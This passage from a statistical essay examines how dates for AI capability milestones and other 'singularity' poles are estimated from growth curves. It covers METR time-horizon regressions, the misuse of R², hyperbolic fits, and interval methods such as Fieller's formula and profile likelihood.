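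There is good evidence that models share errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compares each model's success on a task with the success predicted from the task's length and the model's horizon. The differences between actual and predicted success correlate at 0.38 between models, so some tasks are easier or harder for AI systems generally than their length suggests. The six rows are weaker evidence of the same thing. METR's intervals correspond to standard deviations between 0.37 and 0.54 doublings. Independent errors of that size would scatter the points around the line by about 0.45 doublings, even if progress were steady. The actual scatter is smaller, at 0.34 doublings, but with only six points that could be chance.

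**Errors in each measured point.** Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) point out in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's regression treats each estimated horizon as if it were the true one. If the errors are independent, they show up in the residuals and so widen the interval, which limits the harm. The exception is a point whose date is far from the others. GPT-4 accounts for 77% of S, and if its horizon were one doubling higher, the fitted line at that date would rise by 0.94 doublings, so its small residual is almost no evidence that its measured horizon is accurate.

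Changing only GPT-4's time horizon from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, the two ends of METR's interval, moves the crossing date by eleven months, from August 2027 to July 2028. The whole interval on the crossing date spans fourteen months. GPT-4's time horizon also falls in the range of task lengths where Nguyen and Fithian found length to be a poor guide to difficulty.

METR's published intervals leave out noise in the task lengths. To estimate the effect of this noise, METR added more of it, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a data set with none. The 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed. Applying METR's rough 30% correction to Opus 4.5 alone would delay the crossing date in the example by eight weeks.

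Moving each point at random within its published interval and refitting the line counts the independent errors twice, because the measured points already contain them. It also misses the errors that the points share. METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so its published intervals contain no information about how errors are correlated across models.

The regression assumes that each model's distance from the trend is independent of the next model's. But three of the six models come from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and a company usually builds on its previous model, so an unusually good model may be followed by others that are also above the trend.

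In the extreme case, the indicator follows a random walk with drift, in which each model starts from the last one's level and progress never returns to an underlying line. The average growth rate then depends only on the first and last points, which are 6.51 doublings and 2.70 years apart, giving 2.41 doublings a year. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 at that rate gives December 2027, almost the same date as before, but the standard error rises from two and a half months to about thirteen because it now includes future random steps. The residuals in the example mostly alternate in sign, which is evidence against this extreme, but six points are too few to rule out a milder dependence that would still widen the interval considerably.

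Every interval above assumes that the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line. Ge and colleagues instead fitted a logistic curve to METR's earlier data and put its halfway point at 6 June 2025. The best horizons were then about two hours, so the curve levels off at a few hours and never reaches 167 hours. Horizons of 12 hours and more in 2026 have exceeded that curve, but growth could still level off later. It could also speed up. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the measurements do not settle which path the trend is on, and adds that its own intervals are too narrow because it treats the human task times as known.

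### METR's own date

METR's original paper used the same regression on a longer series, from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in April 2025. It estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days from 10,000 rounds of the three-level bootstrap. METR chose 167 hours as the threshold partly because new employees begin to produce value after about a month, so an AI system with that horizon might be able to learn a job the way they do.

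The central date was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The paper's closing summary gives the interval as mid-2028 to mid-2030, which fits that width, but its introduction extends it to mid-2031. Fitting the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025 gave an earlier date, 2027 or even late 2026, but METR had little confidence in this result because it was based on seven models.

To see which errors mattered, METR altered the data or the analysis in several ways, 10,000 times each, and recalculated the date every time. It resampled the tasks, the attempts and the models. It also varied the task weights and a setting of the logistic fit, and multiplied every task length by a random factor drawn from the spread of human times.

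Resampling the tasks covers the error that models share because of which tasks happened to be in the collection. It cannot cover a flaw common to the whole collection, such as tasks that are tidier than real work, because every resample contains the same flaw. The random factors cover noise in the human times if it is independent from task to task, but not an error that grows with task length. Resampling the models treats them as independent draws, so the interval omits dependence between successive models. It also omits the possibility of a different curve. METR tried linear and hyperbolic fits separately and rejected them because they fitted poorly, but it left future changes in the trend out of the interval. In the paper, METR attributes most of the real uncertainty to such changes and to whether the trend holds outside its tasks.

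At the same 80% level, Fieller's interval for the six-point example runs from October 2027 to May 2028, less than eight months. METR's interval is three times as wide, even though METR had about twice as many models and six years of data. Part of the difference arises because METR extended its line four years beyond its last model, compared with two years in the example. The six-point interval also doesn't account for the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons themselves.

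## What R² does and does not show about growth curves

R² equals 1 when a fitted curve passes through every point, and 0 when the curve does no better than a flat line at the mean of the data. A curve can have a high R² and still give an imprecise date. The line through the six time horizons in the previous section has an R² of 0.98, yet the 95% interval for its crossing date spans fourteen months. Forecasters often quote R² beside a predicted date, where a value of 0.99 makes the date look almost certain.

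### R² and the width of the interval

For a straight line, R² and the number of points n together determine how precisely the data fix the slope. The quantity g from Fieller's interval, which measures the slope's margin of error, can be written as

g = q²(1 − R²)/((n − 2)R²)

The margin of error on the crossing date is at least √g times the time from the average date of the data to the crossing date. With an R² of 0.98, the margin is therefore at least 43% of that time for four data points, 20% for six and 7% for twenty.

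The margin of error on the predicted date depends on the threshold, but R² does not. In the six-point example, the margin is at least six and a half months either side when the threshold is a horizon of 167 hours, and almost ten months when it is 2,000 hours.

R² also rises with how much the indicator has grown. If the six horizons had gone through twice as many doublings with the same scatter around the line, R² would be 0.996 instead of 0.983. Most indicators of technical progress have grown by a large factor, so for most of them any curve that roughly follows the rise gives a high R².

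### One curve with several values of R²

Several definitions of R² give the same number for a least-squares line with an intercept, because the sum of squared deviations from the mean splits exactly into a part the line accounts for and a part that is error. For most other fits this split fails, and the definitions give different numbers. The table shows three of the definitions for the six-point line, first on the logarithms and then after converting the line to an exponential curve in minutes.

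| Definition of R² | Logarithms | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One minus squared errors over squared deviations of the data | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Squared deviations of the fitted values over those of the data | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Squared correlation between data and fitted values | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Tarald Kvålseth had already discussed the misleading results in *Note on the R2 measure of goodness of fit for nonlinear models* (1983). In 1985 he listed eight definitions of R² in use. *Pitfalls of R2*, the guide to the kvr2 software package, which is based on that list, includes power regressions among the cases where the definitions can give dramatically different values. *A Critical Review of Data Science Applications in Resource Recovery* points out that R² can be negative under the first definition, which means that the mean of the data predicts better than the curve.

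Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, tested how well R² identifies the right curve. They computed 26 points on a known three-parameter S-shaped curve and added random noise at six levels, making 2,000 data sets for each level. They then fitted nine S-shaped curves, including the true one, to every data set. Even at the highest noise level, R² hardly fell below 0.99 for any of the nine.

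Adjusted R², which includes a correction for the number of parameters, differed very little between curves. At one low noise level it averaged 0.99998 for the true curve and 0.99958 for a rival logistic curve. AICc, a criterion explained at the end of this section, favoured the true curve over that rival by 16 orders of magnitude. When Spiess and Neumeyer chose the best curve for each data set by adjusted R², they picked the true one 43% of the time at low noise, 48% at medium noise and 35% at high noise. When they used AICc, they picked it 82%, 83% and 49% of the time. Someone extrapolating a trend usually has fewer than 26 points and no guarantee that the true curve is among the candidates, so these rates are probably optimistic for both measures.

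### Unrelated series that rise together

Two unrelated series can have a high R². Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, showed this with random walks, series in which each value is the last one plus a random step. They generated 100 pairs of independent walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. The relationship was significant by the standard test in about three-quarters of the pairs, compared with the 5% expected from a valid test. With five unrelated walks as explanatory variables, R² averaged 0.59 and exceeded 0.7 in 37% of the runs.

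More data doesn't cure this. Giles (2015), in *illustrating spurious regressions*, notes that a larger sample makes the problem worse.

A forecaster who regresses an indicator on time is in a similar position, because time always increases. The random walk with drift from the previous section has no fixed line that it fluctuates around, yet its R² against time approaches 1 as the series gets longer.

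Granger and Newbold recommend fitting the changes from one period to the next as well as the levels. As a real example, they use a study that explained British consumption between 1947 and 1962 by the money stock and by spending that does not depend on income. The corrected R² was 0.99 for the levels and −0.03 for the changes.

They also recommend checking the Durbin–Watson statistic, which compares each residual with the one before. It is near 2 when successive errors are unrelated and near 0 when each error resembles the last. In the British example, it was 0.59 for the regression on levels. For the six time horizons, whose residuals alternate, it is 3.0, which gives no sign of a spurious regression, though six points make this a weak test. The horizons are also poorly suited to fitting changes, because several of the models came out within weeks of each other and measurement error dominates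 the differences between them.

### As many parameters as points

The hyperbola k/(t_s − t) + c has three parameters: the scale k, the pole t_s and the constant c. It can therefore pass exactly through three points, with an R² of 1. For example, the curve 12/(4 − t) − 2 has the values 1, 2 and 4 at t = 0, 1 and 2, and its pole is at t = 4.

For three equally spaced points, the pole depends only on r, the second increase divided by the first. Counting time from the first point, in units of the spacing, it lies at

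t_s = 2r/(r − 1)

If the three values are 1, 2 and 4, the increases are 1 and 2, so r = 2 and t_s = 4. If the last value were 3.5, t_s would be 6, and if it were 4.5, t_s would be about 3.3. An error of one-eighth in a single measurement can therefore lengthen the wait from the first measurement to the predicted date by half or shorten it by a sixth. R² is 1 in all three cases, and because there are no residuals, the forecaster can't see this sensitivity from the fit.

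Real fits usually have a few more points than parameters, but the formula may not show every choice the forecaster made to fit the data. Trying several exponents, starting dates or versions of an indicator and keeping the one with the highest R² uses up information just as fitting another parameter does. So does choosing indicators because their R² peaks at some pole.

### Why a hyperbola fits series that have no pole

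A hyperbola with a distant pole is almost a straight line. To see why, count time from the middle of the data and write the hyperbola's scale and constant as k = bt_s² and c = a − bt_s. Expanding the fraction in powers of t/t_s gives

k/(t_s − t) + c = a + bt + bt²/t_s + bt³/t_s² + …

As t_s grows, every term after bt shrinks towards zero. If the data lie exactly on a rising straight line, R² therefore keeps increasing as the pole moves later, without reaching a maximum at any finite date, so a computer search will return the last date in its range. If the data bend downwards, the t² term has to be negative, which puts the best pole before the first observation.

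A hyperbola fitted to upward-bending data has a finite pole, whatever process produced the data. The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 doubles at every step, so it is exponential and has no pole. The table shows hyperbolic fits to this series at t = 0 to 4 and to its base-2 logarithms, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. For each candidate pole t_s, readers can compute 1/(t_s − t) at the five dates and run an ordinary linear regression of the series on those values.

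| Pole | R², raw values | R², logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.813 |
| 5.5 | 0.999 | 0.869 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.903 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 0.978 |
| 100 | 0.879 | 0.9999 |

R² for the raw values peaks at 0.9992, with the pole near 5.6. Someone who saw only this column would report a close fit and a definite date. R² for the logarithms has no peak and rises towards 1 as the pole moves later.

The predicted date also moves as values are added. The best-fitting pole is about 6.45 after adding 32 at t = 5, and about 7.3 after also adding 64 at t = 6. If the forecaster drops the oldest value each time, keeping five points in the window, the pole moves exactly one time step later with each new value. This happens because the new window (2, 4, 8, 16, 32) is the old one multiplied by two, which doubles k and c but leaves the pole the same distance past the end of the window.

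A hyperbola that matches another curve's slope f′ and curvature f″ at some date has its pole, where it goes to infinity, 2f′/f″ after that date. For an exponential, this is 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, doubling times. A forecaster who fits this hyperbola to raw values that double every four months will therefore get a pole less than a year after the latest data, whatever year the forecast is made. The best hyperbola for the five doubling values, with its R² of 0.9992, gives 52 for the next value instead of 32. One step later, it has passed its pole and gives −88 instead of 64.

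### A dispute over METR's data

Two writers on the forum LessWrong, who use the names Valentin2026 and gjm, argued over this kind of fit in 2025, after METR had added GPT-5 to its chart. Valentin2026 proposed that time horizons follow H = C/(t_s − t)^q, by analogy with condensed-matter physics, where some quantities diverge in this way near a critical point. At q = 1 the mean squared error was a third of the exponential's, and it went on falling as q rose to 40. Valentin2026 preferred values up to 3, since exponents in physical systems are usually of order 1, and since the pole should follow soon after the horizon reaches one month. The fits gave these dates:

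| q | Pole | Days after the previous row's pole | Days from one-month horizon to pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 181 | 32 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 193 | 111 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 195 | 225 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 196 | 362 |

The steps in the third column are regular because this curve's growth rate, as a fraction of its level, is q/(t_s − t). The exponential that gjm fitted to the same raw values grows at 1.84 a year. To match that rate at some date within the data, the hyperbola needs its pole q/1.84 years after that date, so each unit of q should add 198 days, which is very close to the steps in the table. The dates therefore combine the growth rate of an ordinary exponential with an exponent that Valentin2026 had picked largely on other grounds. As q increases, the power law approaches an exponential. At q = 40, the value with the smallest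 error, the pole would fall in the mid-2040s by the same calculation.

gjm found an error in the comparison between the two curves. Valentin2026's code fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons but fitted the exponential to their logarithms, and then compared the squared errors of both in raw units. A fit on logarithms minimises proportional errors, so it accepts a large error in minutes on the longest horizons. Measured in minutes, it will look bad beside any curve that was fitted in minutes.

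In gjm's run of the original code, the squared error was 0.209 for the hyperbola with q = 2 and 1.29 for the exponential. When gjm fitted both curves to the raw values, the exponential's error dropped to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's. An earlier comment by gjm gave 0.141 for the hyperbola, which is still higher than the exponential's error. With both curves fitted to logarithms, the hyperbola's error was about 6.9, much higher than the exponential's.

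Valentin2026 agreed and added a note to the post saying that it contained a big error and that the idea had "so far no experimental confirmation", but still thought the motivation stood. gjm did not claim to have ruled out a pole. A double exponential fitted almost as well as the exponential, and an S-curve fitted the raw values better, although these curves imply very different futures.

The same mistake is possible on a smaller scale with the six horizons from the previous section. A hyperbola k/(t_s − t) + c fitted to the horizons in minutes has an R² of 0.95 and a pole in late May 2026. An exponential fitted to their logarithms seems to fit worse, with an R² of 0.94 when calculated in minutes. But an exponential fitted directly to the minutes has an R² of 0.97, with one parameter fewer than the hyperbola.

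A logarithmic scale is the better choice for time horizons. METR's 95% intervals extend about a factor of two in either direction for both GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), so the errors are roughly the same size when measured in doublings. A fit in minutes gives GPT-4 almost no influence, because a 10% error on Opus 4.5 is nine times GPT-4's entire horizon.

### Lists of historical milestones

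Some of the highest R² values for a curve with a pole come from lists of turning points in the history of life and technology. Korotayev (2018) analysed two of these lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. The physicist Theodore Modis compiled one, with 27 milestones from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet, and Ray Kurzweil used it in *The Singularity Is Near*. The other, by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, has about 20 milestones and starts with the origin of life.

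For each list, Korotayev calculated the rate of change as one divided by the number of years until the next milestone. He then fitted a power law, C/(t_s − t)^β, and looked for the pole, t_s, with the smallest squared error. Modis's list gave a pole in 2029, with β = 1.003 and an R² of 0.9989. Panov's gave 2027, with β = 1.01 and an R² of 0.9991.

These R² values provide very little information about the date. If each milestone comes when half the time remaining before the pole has passed, the gap after a milestone x years before the pole is x/2, and the rate is exactly 2/x, a perfect hyperbola. In Modis's list, the remaining time shrinks by a factor of between 1.5 and 4 from one milestone to the next, so the numerator varies between about 1.3 and 3. The rate varies by eight orders of magnitude, from one milestone in 6 billion years to one in 45 years, so the irregular spacing is negligible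 by comparison on a logarithmic scale.

Any list with a few entries for each power of ten of years before the present will therefore give an R² near 1. R² also does not identify the year. The 27 published dates reproduce the R² of 0.9989 with a pole in 2029, but they still give 0.998 with a pole in 2100. Moving the pole by 71 years makes no difference to a milestone billions of years ago, so the last few entries determine the date. If the numerator is 2, the 45-year gap after 1950 puts the pole in 2040, and the 50-year gap before 1950 puts it in 2000.

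Different ways of fitting the same lists give different dates. Panov treated his milestones as a geometric progression, which Dobrolyubov writes as t_n = t* − T/αⁿ, where t_n is the date of milestone n, t* is the pole and each phase is α times shorter than the one before. With α = 2.67, Panov obtained a pole in 2004. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted a straight line to the gaps between milestones and got 2016 ± 2.9 years for Panov's list and 2058 ± 17.8 for Modis's. They counted Modis's dates back from 2020, but Modis counts from 2000, and correcting this would move 2058 to 2038. They conclude that the pole is almost impossible to estimate reliably.

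Korotayev had his own doubts about the choice and dating of the milestones. He came to take the pattern seriously because Modis and Panov, working independently and with no sources in common, produced nearly the same curve. Their agreement makes it less likely that one person's quirks explain the pattern, but a habit both compilers share, such as recording recent events in finer detail than remote ones, could still explain it. Korotayev accepts that biased perception can produce a hyperbolic series, but attributes these two series mainly to real acceleration.

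He reads the pole as a sign that progress will slow down, not that it will accelerate without limit. He compares this to world population, which followed a hyperbola with an R² of 0.996 from the year 1000 to 1970 and then began to fall below it.

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis assumes that all his milestones are equally important, so that each adds complexity in inverse proportion to the time until the next. He fits a logistic curve, which levels off, and an exponential to the running total of complexity, using each milestone's number instead of its date. The two curves fit about equally well except at the last point, which the exponential overshoots.

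The logistic and exponential curves give very different forecasts. The logistic puts the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078, while the exponential put five between 2009 and 2021. Modis counts none since the 1990s and takes this as evidence against the exponential. It is some evidence, but it depends on his judgment, because he both drew up the list and decides what qualifies for it. Someone who counts modern AI as a milestone would score the forecasts differently. The logistic forecast has not yet been tested, since its first predicted milestone is in 2033.

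### Better ways to compare curves

A fair comparison uses the same data points and the same error scale for every curve, and the forecaster should choose that scale from what is known about the measurement errors. It should also charge each curve for its parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) does this:

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted curve. For independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance, AIC equals n ln(SSE/n) + 2p plus a constant, where SSE is the sum of squared errors. Lower values are better, and a difference of Δ between two curves' AICs corresponds to relative evidence of e^(Δ/2) to 1 in favor of the curve with the lower AIC.

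For the six horizons in minutes, the sum of squared errors is 2,091 for the exponential and 3,082 for the hyperbola. The hyperbola's larger error raises its AIC by 6 × ln(3,082/2,091) = 2.3 relative to the exponential's, and its extra parameter adds 2. The total difference of 4.3 favours the exponential by about 9 to 1, although R² is similar for the two curves, at 0.97 for the exponential and 0.95 for the hyperbola.

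Small samples need a stronger penalty. AICc, which did well in the simulations by Spiess and Neumeyer, adds 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1) to AIC. With six points and five parameters the denominator is zero, which rules out such a fit. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces AIC's 2p with p ln n and performed about as well as AICc.

AIC values from fits to raw data and fits to logarithms are not comparable until the forecaster adds twice the sum of the natural logarithms of the raw values to the AIC of the logarithmic fit. Even then, AIC only ranks the candidate curves, so if all of them are wrong, one still ranks first. AIC also assumes independent errors, but the errors in time horizons measured on the same tasks are not independent.

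Cross-validation relies less on such assumptions. The forecaster leaves out one point, fits each curve to the rest, predicts the missing value, and repeats this for every point. But in a time series, most of the omitted points lie between others, so the test mainly measures how well each curve interpolates. Predicting a date requires extrapolation, so a better test is to fit each curve to only the earlier points and predict the later ones.

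With Claude Opus 4.5 left out of the six horizons, the exponential fitted to the logarithms of the other five predicts 274 minutes for its release date, 14% below the measured 320. The hyperbola fitted to the same five values in minutes has an R² of 0.95, but its pole, where the predicted horizon becomes infinite, falls in late November 2025, within days of Opus 4.5's release on 24 November.

A single held-out point can reveal that a curve is close to a pole, but it cannot distinguish between curves that diverge only later. An exponential and a double exponential may agree within measurement error for another year and still reach a distant threshold years apart. Until later measurements distinguish them, the forecaster has to give a date for each.

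## Putting an interval on a pole

The pole of a hyperbola, t_s, is one of the curve's parameters, so the fit estimates it directly. Its interval is often much wider than a close fit suggests, because curves with very different poles can share the same growth rate over the period the data cover. Upward-bending data therefore give a fairly good estimate of that growth rate but can leave the pole uncertain.

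### The inverse plot

For a pure hyperbola, x = A/(t_s − t), the reciprocal is

1/x = (t_s − t)/A

The reciprocal 1/x falls in a straight line to zero at the pole, so a forecaster can estimate t_s by plotting 1/x against time and extending the line to the time axis.

World population makes a convenient example, because it followed a hyperbola closely until the late twentieth century. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, list the years in which it reached each billion:

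| Year | Population N (billions) | 1/N | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.008 |
| 1927 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| 1960 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.329 |
| 1974 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.268 |
| 1987 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.212 |
| 1999 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.160 |

The least-squares line has a height of 0.4083 at the average date, 1941.8, and falls by 0.004349 a year. It reaches zero after 0.4083/0.004349 = 93.9 years, in September 2035. Finding the pole this way is inverse prediction with a threshold of zero, so Fieller's formula applies unchanged and gives a 95% interval from November 2027 to August 2044.

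The plot also shows where a hyperbola stops fitting. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) plots 1/N using population data up to 2023. The data from 1700 to 2000 follow a line with a pole in 2030, close to the date of 13 November 2026 that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960. The data from the centuries just before 1700 follow a line with a quarter of that slope, which puts the pole in 3130. After 2000 the points bend away from the 1700–2000 line and no longer approach zero.

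### What reciprocals do to the errors

Ordinary least squares assumes that all the plotted values have errors of the same size. In the table, the typical distance from the line is 0.018, which is 1.8% of the value for 1804 but 11% of the value for 1999. The fit therefore treats the 1804 population as more accurately known than the 1999 population, although the 1999 figure is surely the more accurate. If the percentage errors are about equal, the forecaster should instead fit the logarithms of N or weight each reciprocal in proportion to N².

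The distortion is worse for counts. Volcanologists encounter it in the failure forecast method, which estimates when a volcano will erupt or a slope will collapse. Brittle material under increasing strain gives off elastic waves, which grow in number and energy until the whole body fails (Vasseur, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2015, *Heterogeneity*). The method transforms the accelerating earthquake rate into a straight line, typically by taking reciprocals, and estimates the failure time from where the line crosses the time axis.

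Suppose a volcano averages 4 small earthquakes a day early on and 100 a day shortly before an eruption. If the earthquakes occur independently, a typical early day has 2 to 6 and a typical late day has 90 to 110. The reciprocals of these counts range from 0.17 to 0.50 early on and from 0.009 to 0.011 later, so the early range is 165 times as wide. An unweighted fit to the reciprocals still gives every day the same weight.

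Taking reciprocals also introduces a bias. Days with 2 and 6 earthquakes average 4, but the reciprocals of those counts average 0.33, which corresponds to 3. The bias raises the early end of the line, which makes the line steeper and tends to make the estimated failure date earlier. The count for a day without earthquakes has no reciprocal.

Volcanologists routinely applied the method to past eruptions before anyone formally evaluated it. Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011) did so in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, using synthetic data, laboratory experiments in which rock deforms slowly until it breaks, and records from volcanoes. They found that the method's assumptions were inconsistent with the error structure of the data. For counts, the remedy is to fit the hyperbola directly to the untransformed data, using a likelihood based on the Poisson distribution,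 which describes counts of independent random events. The inverse plot is still useful for inspecting the data and choosing a starting value for the fit.

### Profile likelihood for a pole

A profile likelihood works with whatever error distribution suits the data, and it allows for a pole whose uncertainty is lopsided. It also handles the more general power law, x = A/(t_s − t)^α, whose reciprocal is not a straight line unless α = 1. If the percentage errors are about equal, the steps are:

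1. Choose a candidate pole later than the last observation.
2. Hold it fixed and fit the other parameters. Taking logarithms gives ln x = ln A − α ln(t_s − t), so this is an ordinary regression of ln x on ln(t_s − t), and the slope is −α.
3. Record the sum of squared errors, SSE.
4. Repeat for a range of candidate poles. The one with the lowest SSE is the estimate.
5. Keep every candidate whose SSE is below a cut-off. Together they form the interval.

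In large samples, the 95% cut-off allows the log-likelihood to fall 1.92 below its maximum. With normal errors of unknown size this means

n ln(SSE/SSE_min) ≤ 3.84

With few points this interval is too narrow. A better cut-off for small samples is

SSE/SSE_min ≤ 1 + q²/(n − p)

where p is the number of fitted parameters, including the pole, and q is the multiplier from the t-distribution with n − p degrees of freedom.

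The next table gives the profile for the six population figures, first with the exponent fixed at 1 and then with the exponent free.

| Candidate pole | SSE, α = 1 | SSE, α free | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.162 | 0.032 | 0.80 |
| 2030 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.94 |
| 2040 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 1.06 |
| 2060 | 0.126 | 0.019 | 1.28 |
| 2080 | 0.265 | 0.029 | 1.49 |
| 2100 | 0.400 | 0.039 | 1.69 |
| 2140 | 0.633 | 0.057 | 2.08 |
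| None (exponential) | – | 0.163 | – |

With α = 1, the minimum is 0.0134 and occurs with the pole at 2035. The small-sample cut-off is 2.93 times that, or 0.039, which gives an interval from late 2027 to early 2045. This is nearly the same as Fieller's interval on the reciprocals, so the distortion made little difference here.

Fitting the exponent instead of fixing it hardly changes the estimate, which becomes 2039, but widens the interval from 17 years to 124, running from 2014 to 2138. The large-sample cut-off would have given 2023 to 2071, which greatly understates the uncertainty with only six points. A refinement called the modified profile likelihood corrects for the other parameters estimated alongside the pole. Researchers have used it to put intervals on the end of financial bubbles, where the same kind of curve describes prices before a crash.

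### When the interval has no upper end

As the candidate pole moves further into the future, the best-fitting exponent grows and the power law approaches an exponential. The SSE therefore levels off at the SSE of the best-fitting exponential. If that value is below the cut-off, the data do not exclude arbitrarily late poles, and the interval has no upper limit.

For the population figures, the exponential's SSE is 12.7 times the minimum. At the 95% level the cut-off is 4.4 times the minimum, well below the exponential's SSE, so the interval has an upper end. At the 99% level the cut-off is 12.4 times the minimum, and the upper end moves to roughly the year 8000. At the 99.5% level the cut-off is 19.5 times the minimum, which is above the exponential's SSE, so the interval has no upper end.

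If the interval has no upper end, the data are compatible with there being no pole, and the forecaster should report that. METR's time horizons, for example, do not locate a pole. The last date covered by a computer search is not the interval's upper end.

### The trade-off between pole and exponent

The interval in the example widens so much because a larger exponent nearly offsets the effect of a later pole on the growth rate. A power law grows at a relative rate of α/(t_s − t). All the curves in the table grow at about 1.1% a year around 1950, near the middle of the data. They differ mainly in how quickly that rate changes, and measuring this requires a long, accurate series. For these six points, raising α by 0.1 moves the fitted pole about nine years later.

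Johansen and Sornette had this problem with two thousand years of population data, estimates of world output, and six stock-market indices. They call a direct fit "highly degenerate", because many combinations of parameters had errors within a few per cent of each other. They therefore fixed the pole at three dates in turn and estimated only the exponent. When they fitted the logarithm of an index of world share prices, poles in 2040, 2050 and 2060 gave exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A later pole also gave a higher exponent for the other five indices.

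For population, they fixed the pole at 2030, 2040 and 2050. The later poles fitted the recent data better and the early data somewhat worse. When they let the pole vary, the best fit put it near 2078, with an exponent of 1.9.

To narrow this down, Johansen and Sornette added an oscillation that speeds up as the pole approaches. The typical error fell by almost three-quarters, and the best fit put the pole in 2056, with an exponent of 1.4. But the curve now had seven parameters for fewer than 20 data points, and a second solution put the pole in 2079. They also note that all population figures for past centuries come from statistical models. Errors in such figures are unlikely to be independent, and a smooth error shared by neighbouring points can look like an oscillation.

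Their published date is 2052 ± 10. They repeated the fit on eight versions of the population data, which differed by up to three data points at the beginning or end. The poles ranged from 2034 to 2062 and the exponents from 1.20 to 1.46, and the two again mostly rose together. Without the version that stops in 1970, which they treated as discrepant, the poles ranged from 2043 to 2062, and ±10 is about half that range. This isn't a confidence interval, because the versions share most of their data and their poles would lie close together even if the shared data were misleading. The range also leaves out the second solution in 2079.

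A profile can also have several separate dips. Johansen and Sornette fitted a more elaborate oscillating curve to about 2,500 monthly values of the Dow Jones index, discarded most of the solutions because their parameters looked implausible, and kept five. The three best had poles in 2053, 2046 and 2067, with typical errors of 0.23582, 0.23584 and 0.23644. If the monthly errors were independent, the large-sample cut-off would exclude 2067 but not 2046. But successive months of a share index are far from independent, and counting the data as 210 yearly values would leave all three poles inside the interval.

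The forecaster can avoid the trade-off by taking the exponent from theory. Johansen and Sornette cite the economist Michael Kremer's model of population and technology, which implies α = 1, and Bellina and colleagues obtain the same exponent by assuming that growth depends on the number of pairs of people. Setting α to 1 shrinks the interval for the six population figures from 124 years to 17, but the narrower interval is only as reliable as the theory. With α fixed at 2, the exponent Bellina and colleagues find for world output, the same six figures would give a pole in 2128.

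### Randomness in the process

So far, the points have scattered around a fixed curve, as they do when measurement is the only source of error. But events such as wars can also change the later course of growth. On a pure hyperbola, the time left until the pole is 1/(kx), where x is the current level and k is the constant in dx/dt = kx². If a war destroys a tenth of x, the remaining time grows by a ninth, whereas measuring x a tenth too low doesn't change the actual time left. More data can reduce the uncertainty about k, but it can't remove the uncertainty about future wars.

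Roodman (2026), first circulated in 2020, fitted a model with such randomness to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* explains the feedback in the model, in which a larger economy has more capacity to innovate and may double faster. Roodman treats history as one of many paths the world economy could have taken, so each simulated future has its own pole. An explosion is "all but inevitable" in the fitted model, with a median year of 2047.

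Most historical observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the distributions Roodman's model predicted for them. With a well-calibrated model, only a fifth would. The model therefore seems to allow for more randomness than the record contains, although historical estimates of world output are partly smoothed. The median also depends on the assumption that one growth law holds across twelve thousand years and beyond the last observation.

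In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) worked out the effect of randomness exactly for a simple model of AI research. In the model, AI capability A rises in steps, each multiplying it by the same factor. The steps arrive at random times, at an average rate proportional to A^ε. If ε is positive, the average wait shrinks by a fixed proportion with each step, as in Solomonoff's example, so the total wait is finite. With many tiny steps, the model reduces to the growth law dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), so ε is 1/α in the notation of the power law.

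As an illustration, they take ε = 0.39 from a working paper by Chan and colleagues and start with a doubling time of 4.5 months. If every step doubles capability, each wait averages 2^(−0.39) = 0.763 times the one before, so the mean time to the pole is 4.5/(1 − 0.763) = 19 months. The table shows how the spread depends on the size of the steps.

| Each step multiplies capability by | Mean time to pole (months) | 5th to 95th percentile | Standard deviation as share of mean |
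|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 4% |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 14% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 37% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 65% |

These ranges reflect only randomness, because the calculation treats the growth law and its parameters as known. Li and colleagues state that their figures "are not empirical forecasts of AI development". The step size has no direct measurable counterpart, yet it changes the width of the range more than tenfold.

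### Why the forecast may not sharpen

In the model by Li and colleagues, the uncertainty about the pole's date shrinks in absolute terms as the pole approaches, but the relative uncertainty about the remaining time stays constant. This is because, after each step, the rest of the process is a copy of the original, running faster by a fixed factor. With steps that double capability, the standard deviation of the remaining time stays at 37% of the mean. The mean is 19 months at the start and 1.7 months after nine doublings, when the 90% range is 0.85 to 2.8 months.

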